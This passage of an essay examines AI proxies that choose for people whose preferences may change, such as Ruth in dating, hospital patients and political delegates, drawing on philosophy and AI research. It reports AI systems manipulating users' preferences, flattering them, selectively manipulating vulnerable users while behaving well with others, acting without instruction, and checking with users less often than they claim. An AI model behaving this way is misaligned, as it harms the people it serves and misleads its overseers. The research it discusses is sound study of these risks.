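The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* also counts falling in love and changing one's place in society as likely cases. How far the argument applies to Ruth depends on why the preference is missing from her profile. If she is already attracted to a friend but hasn't recognised it, a relationship with a woman would be a new experience of an attraction she already has. If the preference hasn't formed yet, the relationship might also change what she wants from life.

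### What other people's experience can tell her

The main reply is that a person can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) imagine a funfair with a Mystery Closet. Entry is free, the experience inside is unlike any Mary has had, and all of its thousands of customers greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent reason to go in. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know enough to avoid it.

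Dougherty and colleagues add that Mary can watch how people behave during an experience and compare the experience with similar things she has tried. If salty food has always revolted her, she probably won't like Vegemite. When testimony is divided, she can treat the choice as a gamble. A blog post, *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025), makes a similar case for learning from people who resemble us, and points out that parents deciding whether to have a second child already know what having the first was like.

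All this is encouraging for a proxy because it could draw on reports from thousands of people who have had a relationship, even though it can't imagine one for Ruth.

Paul answers that we can't learn enough about any one person from the available data. Surveys of parents' happiness give mixed results, and a woman can't learn from an average which kind of parent she would be. Paul suspects that more research will help only up to a point, because a person may need to have the experience to find out which group she belongs to.

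Paul also thinks that relying on the data would shut people out of their own decisions. Her example is Sally, who has always believed a child would make her happy but stays childless because the data suggest that is the better choice. Paul finds this bizarre, but Dougherty and colleagues disagree because they think Sally has changed her mind based on what she learned about how well her own preferences would be satisfied.

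They seem right about Sally, but finding the right group is much harder in Ruth's case. The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, shows why. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one can't assume her own chance is 50%. A proxy would look for women who resemble Ruth, and her profile at 25 puts her among straight women. Suppose 2% of straight women would be glad of a relationship with a woman, compared with 90% of women who have an unrecognised attraction to women. To know which figure applies to Ruth, the proxy needs to know whether she has the attraction, which is what it was trying to find out.

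People might not want to rely on data in love, even when it is accurate. In an experiment, Oktar and Lombrozo asked people to choose between two romantic partners: one who was the better match according to a method described as accurate, and one they clicked with. People strongly preferred the second.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul suggests asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, rather than whether it would be better. Ruth could tell a proxy that she wants to find out, without predicting the result. But the question doesn't help someone who has to choose between two unfamiliar lives, and curiosity may be a poor reason to enter a relationship that the other person takes seriously.

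### Weighing the present self against later ones

Even if a proxy could predict fairly well what Ruth will value at 32, it would still have to decide how much those values should count while she is 25. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew came to this problem through more than a decade of being unable to decide whether to adopt a child. He thought parenthood might change his values, making time with a child matter more to him than time with friends. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he treats himself as a group of selves with different values, which has to reach a decision much as a committee would.

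His proposal, which Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, develops at length, is to take a weighted average of what the different selves value:

$$U(\text{option}) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(\text{option})$$

Here *u* is how much self *i* values the option, and *w* is the weight that self receives. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose Ruth's proxy can show her only men (option A) or equal numbers of men and women (option B). At 25 she gives A 8 points out of 10 and B 5. At 32 she gives A 2 and B 7. If the present self has weight *w* and the later self has the rest, then

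$$U(A) = 8w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 6w$$

$$U(B) = 5w + 7(1-w) = 7 - 2w$$

A wins only if 2 + 6*w* > 7 − 2*w*, which means *w* > 0.625. With equal weights, B wins 6 to 5.

Someone has to choose *w*, and no one who could choose it is neutral. Ruth at 25 has an obvious interest in a high value, and her later self can't take part in the choice. A company that leaves *w* at 1, as most settings in effect do, gives the later Ruth no say.

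The example also assumes that the proxy knows Ruth will change. Pettigrew's method allows for doubt by counting each possible later self in proportion to how likely she is. If there is a probability *p* that Ruth changes as described, and otherwise she keeps her present values, A wins whenever

$$p\,(1-w) < 0.375$$

If the chance of change is 5%, A is better than B under any weighting, even one that gives the present self no weight. A weighting could favour B only if the proxy put that chance above 37.5%.

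Suppose the proxy instead takes a milder option and shows Ruth mostly men and a few women. She loses only 0.1 points if she never changes, and she values the option at 7 if she does. With equal weights and the same 5% chance, this option scores 7.88 and A scores 7.85. The margin is tiny, but it shows that concern for an unlikely later self can justify a small loss when it can't justify a large one.

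These sums assume that Ruth's points mean the same thing at both ages, and nobody knows how to check that. If a point at 32 stands for twice as much satisfaction as a point at 25, the later scores become 4 and 14, and A needs a weight above 0.77 instead of 0.625. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales of different selves. In a 2022 response, Paul doubted that such comparisons are meaningful, citing work on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare. She also objected that the method makes a person balance the interests of her future selves as if they were strangers, when they are supposed to be her.

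### When the choice decides which later self exists

So far we have assumed that Ruth will become the same person whichever option the proxy takes. But if meeting women is what changes her, a proxy that shows her only men prevents the change.

Pettigrew's cases include Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a conservation job. She values conformity a little more than directing her own work, but police work allows so little self-direction that it would frustrate her as she is now. People's values tend to adapt to their jobs, though, so if she joins the police she will probably come to value conformity more. Her police self would then be slightly more content than her conservation self. Cheragh, who wants to write a novel, would regret either choice. Writing it would raise her literary standards until the book no longer met them, and she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't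 write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

Suppose Ruth would change only under option B. If the proxy shows her only men (A), she reaches 32 with her old values and gives A 8 points. If it shows her both men and women (B), she changes and gives B 7. When the proxy scores each option by the values Ruth would have at each age under that option, A gets 8 at both ages, while B gets 5 now and 7 later. A wins however the proxy weights the two ages. The 2 points that a changed Ruth would give A are not counted, because she wouldn't change under A.

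The philosopher Rachael Briggs has proposed a similar rule, which counts the preferences a person actually comes to have and ignores those she would have had in some other life. This is a sensible way to avoid counting the preferences of people who never exist, but it gives a proxy an incentive to prevent changes that would make Ruth harder to please. If the proxy instead lets the changed Ruth judge both options, the threshold is again 0.625, but the decision then depends partly on the preferences of a version of Ruth who may never exist.

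Later approval can't settle the matter either. Ruth might be glad at 32 that her proxy showed her women, but if it hadn't, she might be living happily with a man and be glad of that. Pettigrew warns against this reasoning with the example of Deborah, who knows that if she conceives while carrying a certain virus, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about 40. If she went ahead, she would love that child and wouldn't wish for a different one, but that is hardly a reason to conceive now when she could wait three months.

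### Wanting to become someone who wants it

People can work towards values they don't yet hold, as the philosopher Agnes Callard describes in *Aspiration* (2018). Someone who wants to appreciate wine begins with little idea of what there is to appreciate. She tastes, reads and listens to people who know more, and gradually comes to understand better why she is doing it. Callard calls such provisional reasons proleptic. They let a person begin rationally before she can say what the result is worth. Callard thinks parenthood often works this way too, since many people spend years preparing for it before they decide.

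Aspirations are a problem for proxies that learn from choices. Someone who is trying to like opera may still skip most of the arias, and a recommendation system that follows her behaviour will play her less opera. In the gambling experiment, choices seemed to predict new choices slightly better than instructions did, but an aspiring person does not want her proxy to extend the pattern of her past choices. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, yet he would like to value frivolity a little more. Spending time with his friend Gail would probably help him do so, but a proxy that planned his week around his present tastes would keep him away from her.

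At 25 Ruth isn't trying to become someone who loves women, and a proxy can't adopt that aspiration for her. If she began to wonder about it at 28, she might reasonably ask for introductions that her past choices didn't support. An aspiration can also be hopeless, or mainly a response to other people's disapproval. The Latter-day Saints who tried to reduce their same-sex attraction were sincere, but their attractions hardly changed.

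### What a better-informed Ruth would want

Another approach relies on the preferences Ruth would have if she knew enough, rather than those of her younger or older self. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton illustrates it with Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who understood his body and circumstances would want him to drink clear fluids, and for Railton that makes the fluids good for him.

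Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to do, which may differ from what the informed Lonnie would want for himself. For example, an informed Ruth might have no use for a document that explains attraction but still want the actual Ruth to read it. The informed self also starts from the person's own desires, so Railton's account doesn't impose an outsider's idea of a good life.

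David Sobel (1994) objected in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that nobody could be informed enough to compare whole lives. To know what a life is like, a fully informed adviser would have to experience it from the inside. But living in a closed Amish community may include not knowing what other lives are available, and an adviser who remembers those lives can't experience that. Even if she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she still has to judge between lives that each looked best by its own standards.

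In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argued that a fully informed adviser might not have the right to speak for the person being advised. People can appreciate some experiences only if they have certain traits, and no single personality has all of those traits. An adviser who could take in every possible life would need to be so different from the person that she could reasonably ask why this stranger's wishes should guide her.

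These objections are strongest against an adviser who knows everything. Lonnie's adviser needed only one medical fact. A proxy could also aim for what Ruth would want if she knew a few relevant facts, such as that many women who call themselves straight have felt some attraction to women. This is much more practical, but somebody has to choose the facts, and different facts might change what she would want.

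Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a superhumanly intelligent machine serving humanity should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would act only where their extrapolated wishes agreed. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this serves Fred better by handing him box B.

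Yudkowsky saw that most cases are less clear than Fred's. He used "spread" for uncertainty about where the extrapolation ends up, "muddle" for conflict within it, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. All three are nearly absent in Fred's case but could be large in Ruth's. Distance is also a practical problem, because if a proxy can't explain to Ruth why it has started showing her women, she will probably think it is broken.

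### Could extrapolation reach an unrecognised orientation?

In principle it could. If Ruth is already attracted to a friend but mistakes it for admiration, a Ruth who understood her feelings would recognise the attraction. Her informed preferences would therefore include it, even though her answers and dating history would not. This is an advantage over Pettigrew's method, which cannot be applied until somebody predicts what a later self will value.

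But to work out what an informed Ruth would want, the proxy has to know which fact she is missing. Fred's helper could see into the boxes, while Ruth's proxy can't see whether her feeling for her friend is attraction. It would need evidence available at the time that distinguishes attraction from friendship, such as how she responds to other women. It would also need to know how she would react to learning that she was attracted to her friend. She might want to date women, or decide that her life with a man suits her, and both could be well-informed choices.

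A language model could certainly write a convincing speech in the voice of the informed Ruth. The speech would probably have the same fault as the digital twins' answers, which stayed close to the typical answer for people with similar profiles. No retest could expose this fault, because there is no fully informed Ruth to compare the speech with.

If the preference is untried, the proxy has to imagine Ruth having a new experience as well as learning new facts, and predict how she would respond. If it is unformed, there may be no single result. One sequence of friendships and jobs might leave her wanting a woman, and another, equally informative, might not, so the proxy would be choosing which of these possible selves to represent.

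### How a proxy changes the person it serves

A proxy can change what Ruth wants by choosing whom she meets, and also by telling her its predictions. In *We Experiment on Human Beings!*, Christian Rudder (2014), a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, reported that the site told some pairs they were a 90% match when its formula rated them at 30%. Those pairs were more likely to get into a conversation than similar pairs who saw the true figure. A service that measured only conversations might have concluded that the 90% figure was right.

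Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the most careful analysis of what follows when an AI system can change the preferences it serves. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a machine that acts step by step. In each state *s* the machine takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function *R* says how good the step was. Carroll and colleagues add *θ*, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The machine's action can change both the world and the person:

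$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Carroll and colleagues give each cognitive state its own reward function, so the same step can be good by one self's standards and bad by another's. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no plan is best by the standards of every self the person could become.

The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Before he believes any of them, Bob rates each exposure −100. If he becomes a believer, he rates it +100 and wants it to continue. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he makes them, three rounds of exposure total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, which is better than leaving him alone. The system therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he opposed this at the start.

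The same mathematics can also describe a story in which the influence looks desirable. For example, a music teacher might put a reluctant pupil through one miserable term, after which the pupil loves to play. This case cannot be distinguished from Bob's by the numbers alone.

### Eight answers and where each goes wrong

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose evaluation the machine should maximise.

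| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's self rates that moment | The machine gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The last self rates everything | The machine gains from any influence the last self approves of |
| Initial reward | The first self rates everything | The machine can lock in old preferences or make later selves miserable |
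| Natural shifts | The selves the person would have had without the machine | It gives up on helping her improve on that path, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each moment's self, provided that the person changes just as she would have without the machine | Often the machine may do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays off at once, and the machine can't plan |
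| Privileged reward | One self that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to justify the pick, and pursuing her goals can turn the person against them |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each with a veto | Often the machine may do nothing |

Engagement-driven recommendation systems are closest to real-time reward. Suppose Ruth gets 5 points a week from her dating app and would get 6 if she became less choosy, but pushing her to lower her standards would annoy her enough to lose 10 points. The app would make up the loss in ten weeks and come out ahead from the eleventh. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If the person's average rating would be higher after the change than under any plan that leaves her unchanged, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

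Planning for a shorter period removes this incentive but leaves others. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces trust in the site later, so only a system that plans for a short period favours it. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning period removes every incentive to influence people.

Final reward counts only the last self's judgment and ignores what earlier selves thought. This may look better because people often judge best in hindsight, but it lets a machine score perfectly by persuading the last self to approve. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to the standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers, and suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter users.

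Ruth's dating setting follows the rule of serving the first self. Under this rule, a machine has nothing to gain from changing what a person will want, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can change the person anyway. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy, but once he is one he will hate it. A machine that serves his first self pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now gives every round −10. The rule also preserves whatever is wrong with the first self. If a therapy chatbot learns its goals from Charlie while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging them after he would have begun to question them.

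Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition falls under privileged reward. Derek's case illustrates a risk here too, because a machine that serves the goals of an ideal Ruth might leave the actual Ruth less like that ideal.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, lets a proxy follow a plan only if every self the person could become thinks it at least as good as having no proxy. From those plans, the proxy picks one that can't be made better for any self without being made worse for another. In Ruth's case, option A gets 8 points at 25 and 2 at 32, while option B gets 5 and 7. If having no proxy is worth 4 to both selves, the later Ruth vetoes A, and B goes ahead because both prefer it to having no proxy. If it is worth 6 to both, each self vetoes one of the options and the proxy has to do nothing.

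The rule is attractive where it applies, but it depends on knowing what would happen without the machine, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. It may be especially so with dating, because many people now meet through apps, and a proxy that shows Ruth nobody affects her too. The rule also gives a veto to every self she could become, including strange ones that hardly anyone would want to consult.

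The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues picked the numbers to show that each rule can fail, so the examples don't show how often it would. The model also can't directly represent a person's wishes about their own preferences, such as Giang's wish to value frivolity more. Adding such wishes might help separate welcome from unwelcome influence, at least for people who have them.

### Recognising a preference or producing one

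If Ruth's proxy shows her women and she falls in love with one, the proxy may have helped her recognise an attraction she already felt, let her discover how she responds to something new, or pushed her into wanting something she otherwise wouldn't have. Her own opinion won't settle which of these happened. In the photograph experiment, many people gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and people who say TikTok knew they were queer can't tell from memory what the app changed.

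One useful test is whether the influence could have worked equally well in the other direction. If a proxy could have led Ruth just as easily to want only men, her preference reflects the proxy more than it reflects her. If she responds to one kind of introduction and stays indifferent to others, the change looks more like recognition or discovery.

A dating service could study this with consenting users. Suppose it recruits 1,000 women who call themselves straight but have expressed some doubt about the label, and 1,000 who haven't. It shows women's profiles to a random half of each group. A year later, 60 of the 500 doubtful women who saw the profiles report an attraction to women, compared with 30 of the 500 who didn't. Among those without doubts, the figure is 5 in both halves. The profiles made a difference only among women who had already expressed doubt, as one would expect if they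 helped people recognise a preference they already had. If the profiles had added 30 women in both groups, the service would have more reason to worry that it was creating the preference.

Even the first result wouldn't be conclusive, because people who doubt their label might also be easier to influence. An increase among women without doubts could come from preferences they had never tried, which would leave no earlier sign. Following everyone after the introductions stopped would help, since a preference that depended on the service's encouragement would be more likely to fade. The half who saw only men were also influenced.

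Nobody has published such an experiment, but researchers have recently measured how readily AI systems influence people in other ways. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Political opinions are probably much easier to change than attractions, so a proxy is more likely to change what Ruth calls herself, or what she thinks she should look for in a partner, than which sex attracts her.

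In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win high ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. Real people may react differently, but a developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss such behaviour.

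In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might be distorting users' beliefs, replacing their value judgements or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. The study measured the potential for such effects and couldn't see whether users' values had changed afterwards. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so a dating service that judged its proxy by user ratings might reward influence that it should prevent.

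## Which choices can be left to a proxy

Most of the choices people might hand to a proxy are far less delicate than whom they date. Nobody wants to approve every carton of milk. A simple rule is that a proxy should go ahead without asking when

$$p \times L < c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the profile is wrong about the choice, *L* is what the person loses if it is wrong, and *c* is the time and attention she spends answering a question.

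Suppose Ruth's proxy orders her groceries. There is a 10% chance that it is wrong about which yoghurt she likes. She loses 5 points if it buys the wrong one and 1 point if it asks her a question. The expected loss from not asking is 0.5 points, so the proxy should just buy the yoghurt. Now suppose it is deciding whether to hide all women from her permanently. The chance of a mistake is only 3%, but she would lose 500 points. The expected loss from not asking is 15 points, so the proxy should ask before setting the filter, even though it is surer about this than about the yoghurt.

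An assistant that asked only when it was less than 95% sure would get both cases wrong, because it would ask about the yoghurt but not about the filter. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise such fixed thresholds and propose weighing the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands, which is close to the rule above. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with gains of up to 1.36 points of utility where questions demanded a lot of effort.

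*DelegationBench* (2026) used 156 invented scenarios and found that every model it tested checked with the user less often when acting than it said it should when judging a proposed action. A developer who only asks a model about when it should check with the user will therefore overestimate how often it does.

### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that asking would reveal the mistake. Recent tests of when agents should ask make much the same assumption. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent has to choose from four suppliers the cheapest one that can deliver in time, but the client hasn't said how long she can wait. The agent can search the documents or ask her. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) values a question by how much worse the agent's plan could turn out without the answer. The person answering has the facts in a set of notes.

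Ruth at 25 has no such notes. Let *q* be the chance that her answer would expose the error if there is one. A question is then worth asking only if

$$p \times q \times L > c$$

With yoghurt, *q* is close to 1. With the filter, suppose that only one in 20 of the women whose profile is wrong could say so at 25. Asking is then worth 0.03 × 0.05 × 500, or 0.75 points, which is less than the 1 point lost by asking. A developer who applied the formula mechanically would skip the question and set the filter, even though the filter has an expected loss of 15 points. If a question can't reduce that loss, the proxy has to do something else.

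A filter also removes the evidence that would show it is wrong. If the proxy buys the wrong yoghurt, Ruth finds it in the fridge. Suppose that when the profile is wrong, she has a 50% chance of complaining each week. After ten weeks without a complaint, Bayes' rule reduces the chance of an error from 10% to about 0.01%. But if the filter never shows her any women, she has nothing to complain about, and after ten years without a complaint the chance that the filter is wrong is still 3%. Software that treats silence as approval in both cases will raise its estimate that the filter is right without any new evidence.

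Developers may not notice either. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) point out in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* that companies typically judge an AI adviser by how helpful its advice seems during the conversation, not by how things turn out. Ruth might rate her proxy's suggestions highly for years because she can rate only the people it shows her.

Much of the loss comes from how long the error lasts. The 500-point loss might be one point a week for nearly ten years. If something revealed the mistake within 20 weeks, the loss would be at most 20 points and the expected loss at most 0.6, and the proxy could reasonably go ahead. So a temporary filter that lets some evidence through can be acceptable even when a permanent one isn't.

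### Matching the remedy to the gap

What a proxy can do instead of asking depends on why the preference is missing.

| Missing preference | Private disclosure | Asking again | Showing options | Reversible trial | Leaving the choice open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Best remedy, if she trusts the service | Helps once she feels safe | Unnecessary, and may expose her | Unnecessary, and may expose her | Lets her act without telling the proxy |
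| Unrecognised | No help yet | Helps if she has noticed since | May help her notice | May help her notice, at more risk | Leaves room to act on it later |
| Untried | No help yet | No help until she has tried it | Helps only if looking is enough | Best remedy | Keeps a chance meeting possible |
| Unformed | No help | Helps only after it forms | May create the preference | May create the preference | Best remedy |

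The proxy usually can't tell which row Ruth belongs in, so it needs remedies that do little harm if it guesses wrong. Leaving the choice open helps in every row and exposes nobody, but Ruth has more to sort through herself. Showing options is much safer if the service makes the same offer to everyone than if it does so only for people it suspects of something.

Few trials are completely reversible. Ruth can leave a date early, but she can't undo her cousin's having seen her there.

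### Medicine, where the patient may never correct the mistake

Hospitals have relied on human proxies for decades. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults can't decide for themselves when key decisions arise. A relative or friend, called a surrogate, then tries to choose what the patient would have chosen.

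Surrogates are not very good at predicting which treatment a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and surrogates guessed their answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. However, a later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate.

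*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 79% of the time for the patients' current health, but only 58% of the time for dementia. They did worst on the condition patients had not experienced. Patients' own answers are also least informed there, so even a surrogate who predicted them perfectly would only be matching the patients' guesses about what they would want.

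The claim in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that surrogates do no better than chance seems too harsh, because a coin toss would be right only about half the time on a yes-or-no question. But a high score can also mean very little when nearly everyone would make the same choice. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates correctly predicted for 96% of 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug, but identified only one of the five who would have refused it. Answering "yes" for all 200 would have been right 97.5% of the time.

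Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the patient preference predictor, a computer program that would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. Critics objected that basing a decision on a patient's age and religion hardly respects her as an individual. Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised version, the P4, a language model that would be trained further on the patient's own e-mails, medical records, interviews or other writing. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply to the published objections and say they are still working on a prototype.

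Simpler systems already do about as well as surrogates. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used data on 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than the participants' own partners. As with the stroke drug, whether that is impressive depends on how many people said yes. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found that GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, and more answers did not raise it further.

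Earp and colleagues expect more from a rich personal profile. They cite the agents that Park's team built from two-hour interviews, and say that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates manage. But that 85% is measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, the agents match only 68% of them, the same as the surrogates' figure. The agents and surrogates were also tested on different questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether a P4 would do better or worse than surrogates.

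Another objection is that the model might fall back on the most common view in its general training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that testing will settle. That is fair in principle, but the mega-study of digital twins found that they did tend towards generic answers, so developers now have to show that they have overcome the problem.

Testing is difficult because the patient can't confirm the prediction. If doctors withhold treatment, she may die, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues accept all this and recommend comparing predictors on imaginary cases, while the people concerned can still answer. That would show which method best reproduces a healthy person's opinion, but not what that person would want after six months of paralysis.

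The delegation rule fails here too. An unconscious patient cannot be asked anything, so *c* is infinite and the rule would approve every decision by every proxy. It is more useful to compare the proxy with whoever would otherwise decide, as Earp and colleagues also do. A tired, frightened relative who is right two times in three is not a high standard, and some patients have no relatives.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) criticizes personalized patient preference predictors (P4s), models that predict which treatment a patient would choose. On this argument, if the patient's records contain her views on the decision, doctors and relatives can read them, and the model only removes the context of when, to whom and how seriously she said them. If the records don't contain her views, the model will still give a confident answer.

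Marchegiani's example is Alice, who has severe injuries from a car crash. For most of her life she belonged to a church that opposed withdrawing life support, and she often said that she agreed. Lately she had confided to a friend that she had doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. A model trained on all these statements would probably reproduce the view she expressed most often. Marchegiani would instead have software find Alice's relevant statements and show them word for word, with dates and sources. If there were none, the software could return nothing.

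The dilemma is a little too simple. Someone's wishes may be implied by a hundred small remarks about independence, none of which mentions a ventilator, and a model might combine remarks that a search would miss. For a preference like Alice's, though, which was changing and partly withheld, the dated quotations seem clearly better. But Marchegiani acknowledges that a search through private messages may reveal an affair or the patient's sexual orientation to her family, in her own words.

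Funer and Hempeler add that a written directive is the patient's decision as well as good evidence of what she wants, whereas a prediction only estimates what she would have decided. They would therefore follow her explicit instructions first, then her presumed wishes, and her best interests if nobody knows her wishes. This seems right for most treatment choices, although a directive can't express a preference the patient hadn't discovered when she signed it.

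Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should predict a patient's deeper values rather than what he would actually have chosen. If a patient's terror of needles made him refuse injections, they would not withhold an intravenous drug once he was unconscious. That is humane, but somebody then has to decide which of his refusals came from fear and which from his values.

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a tool that predicts what a patient would want, but they wanted surrogates to control how doctors used it. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. A predictor can be wrong fairly often if it only gives the family one more piece of evidence, but not if it decides alone, because nobody may be left to report the error. When there is time, doctors can also start a treatment for an agreed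 period and then review it, which keeps the choice open while the family learns more.

### Dating, and the difference between sex and type

In dating, a person can usually answer questions about her preferences and can change her mind later, but the proxy's filter may keep her from ever having a reason to. The seriousness of this risk depends on what the filter removes.

A filter by sex is right for most people and saves them a lot of time. It also spares others from being introduced to people who aren't interested in them. But when the filter is wrong for someone, it wrongly hides everyone of the excluded sex. Filters by type, such as height, job or taste in music, are slightly wrong for nearly everyone, because single stated preferences barely predict whom people like. Each error does less harm, though, because plenty of suitable people remain.

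Filters exclude many more people when someone combines several of them. Suppose 1,000 people nearby fit Ruth's age range, and she sets five filters that each remove half of those left. She will see about 31 people, and most of the other 969 will have been excluded for something that would hardly have mattered to her in person. A proxy should therefore use height or hobbies to rank people, not to exclude them. It should still exclude people on a few firm conditions, such as whether they want children or whether they are a former partner she has blocked.

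When a proxy filters matches by sex, it matters a lot who set the filter. If Ruth chose to see only men, the proxy should respect that, and can remind her now and then that the setting exists. If the proxy inferred the filter from her history, it would be acting without her instruction on a guess about her most personal preferences, much as Luo's agent did when it wrote him a MoltMatch profile he hadn't asked for.

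Some people would object to any hint that they might want to reconsider. Relatives have long told lesbians that they just haven't met the right man, and a proxy that slipped men into their suggestions "to be safe" would do the same. And most of the Australians who called themselves gay or lesbian kept that label. A service can avoid this by asking every user, in the same words, whether they ever want to see people outside their settings. If someone says no, it should not suggest such people or ask again.

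For users who say yes, private browsing is a sensible first step because it exposes nobody. Introductions can follow if the user asks for them. The people she might meet should also have a choice, since some would be happy to meet a woman who is still working things out and others are tired of doing so.

### Politics, where people change their minds by talking

An AI delegate that voted or negotiated for a citizen would also rely on answers the citizen gave in the past. Deliberative polling is a good way to test such a delegate. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. Organisers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to read balanced briefing papers, talk in moderated small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

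In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues did this with 523 American voters over a long weekend in Texas. Their paper, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), reports some very large changes. The share of Republican participants who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from 79% before the event to 40% afterwards.

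At least 39 of every 100 Republicans must have changed their answer. By the time they left, a delegate that repeated what each of them had said on arrival would have been right for at most 61 of every 100, compared with 60 for a delegate that knew nothing about them and assumed they all rejected the policy.

For a proper test, researchers would build delegates from the first survey alone, let them read the same briefing papers and perhaps argue with one another, and compare their final answers with those of the people they represent. As with digital twins, the researchers should count the people who changed their minds as a separate group.

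In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Daniel Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to stand in for individuals in a process for finding consensus. They count a stand-in as successful if the process reaches an equivalent outcome with it, and they concluded that this was feasible. The result is encouraging, but the task is easier than predicting what someone will think after a weekend of argument, and it doesn't show that a model built from the person's earlier answers could do that. The weak results for digital twins, especially for people with strong political views, give some reason to doubt that it could.

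A delegate could fairly represent either the opinion a person holds now or the one they would hold after deliberation, but its developer should say which. The later opinion isn't obviously the right one to represent, because ordinary elections count the opinions of people who haven't studied briefing papers, and even a well-run discussion influences people. A delegate that aims at the later opinion has to predict a view the person may not form until they have heard the arguments.

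The delegation rule works especially badly for voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so the expected loss from a wrong vote is close to zero, and each person could conclude that she may as well delegate. But a million delegates running on the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, while human voters don't all make mistakes for the same reason. Suppose the model votes "yes" for 30,000 people who would have voted "no", and "no" for 10,000 who would have voted "yes". That moves the margin by 40,000 votes towards "yes", even though 96% of the model's votes were correct.

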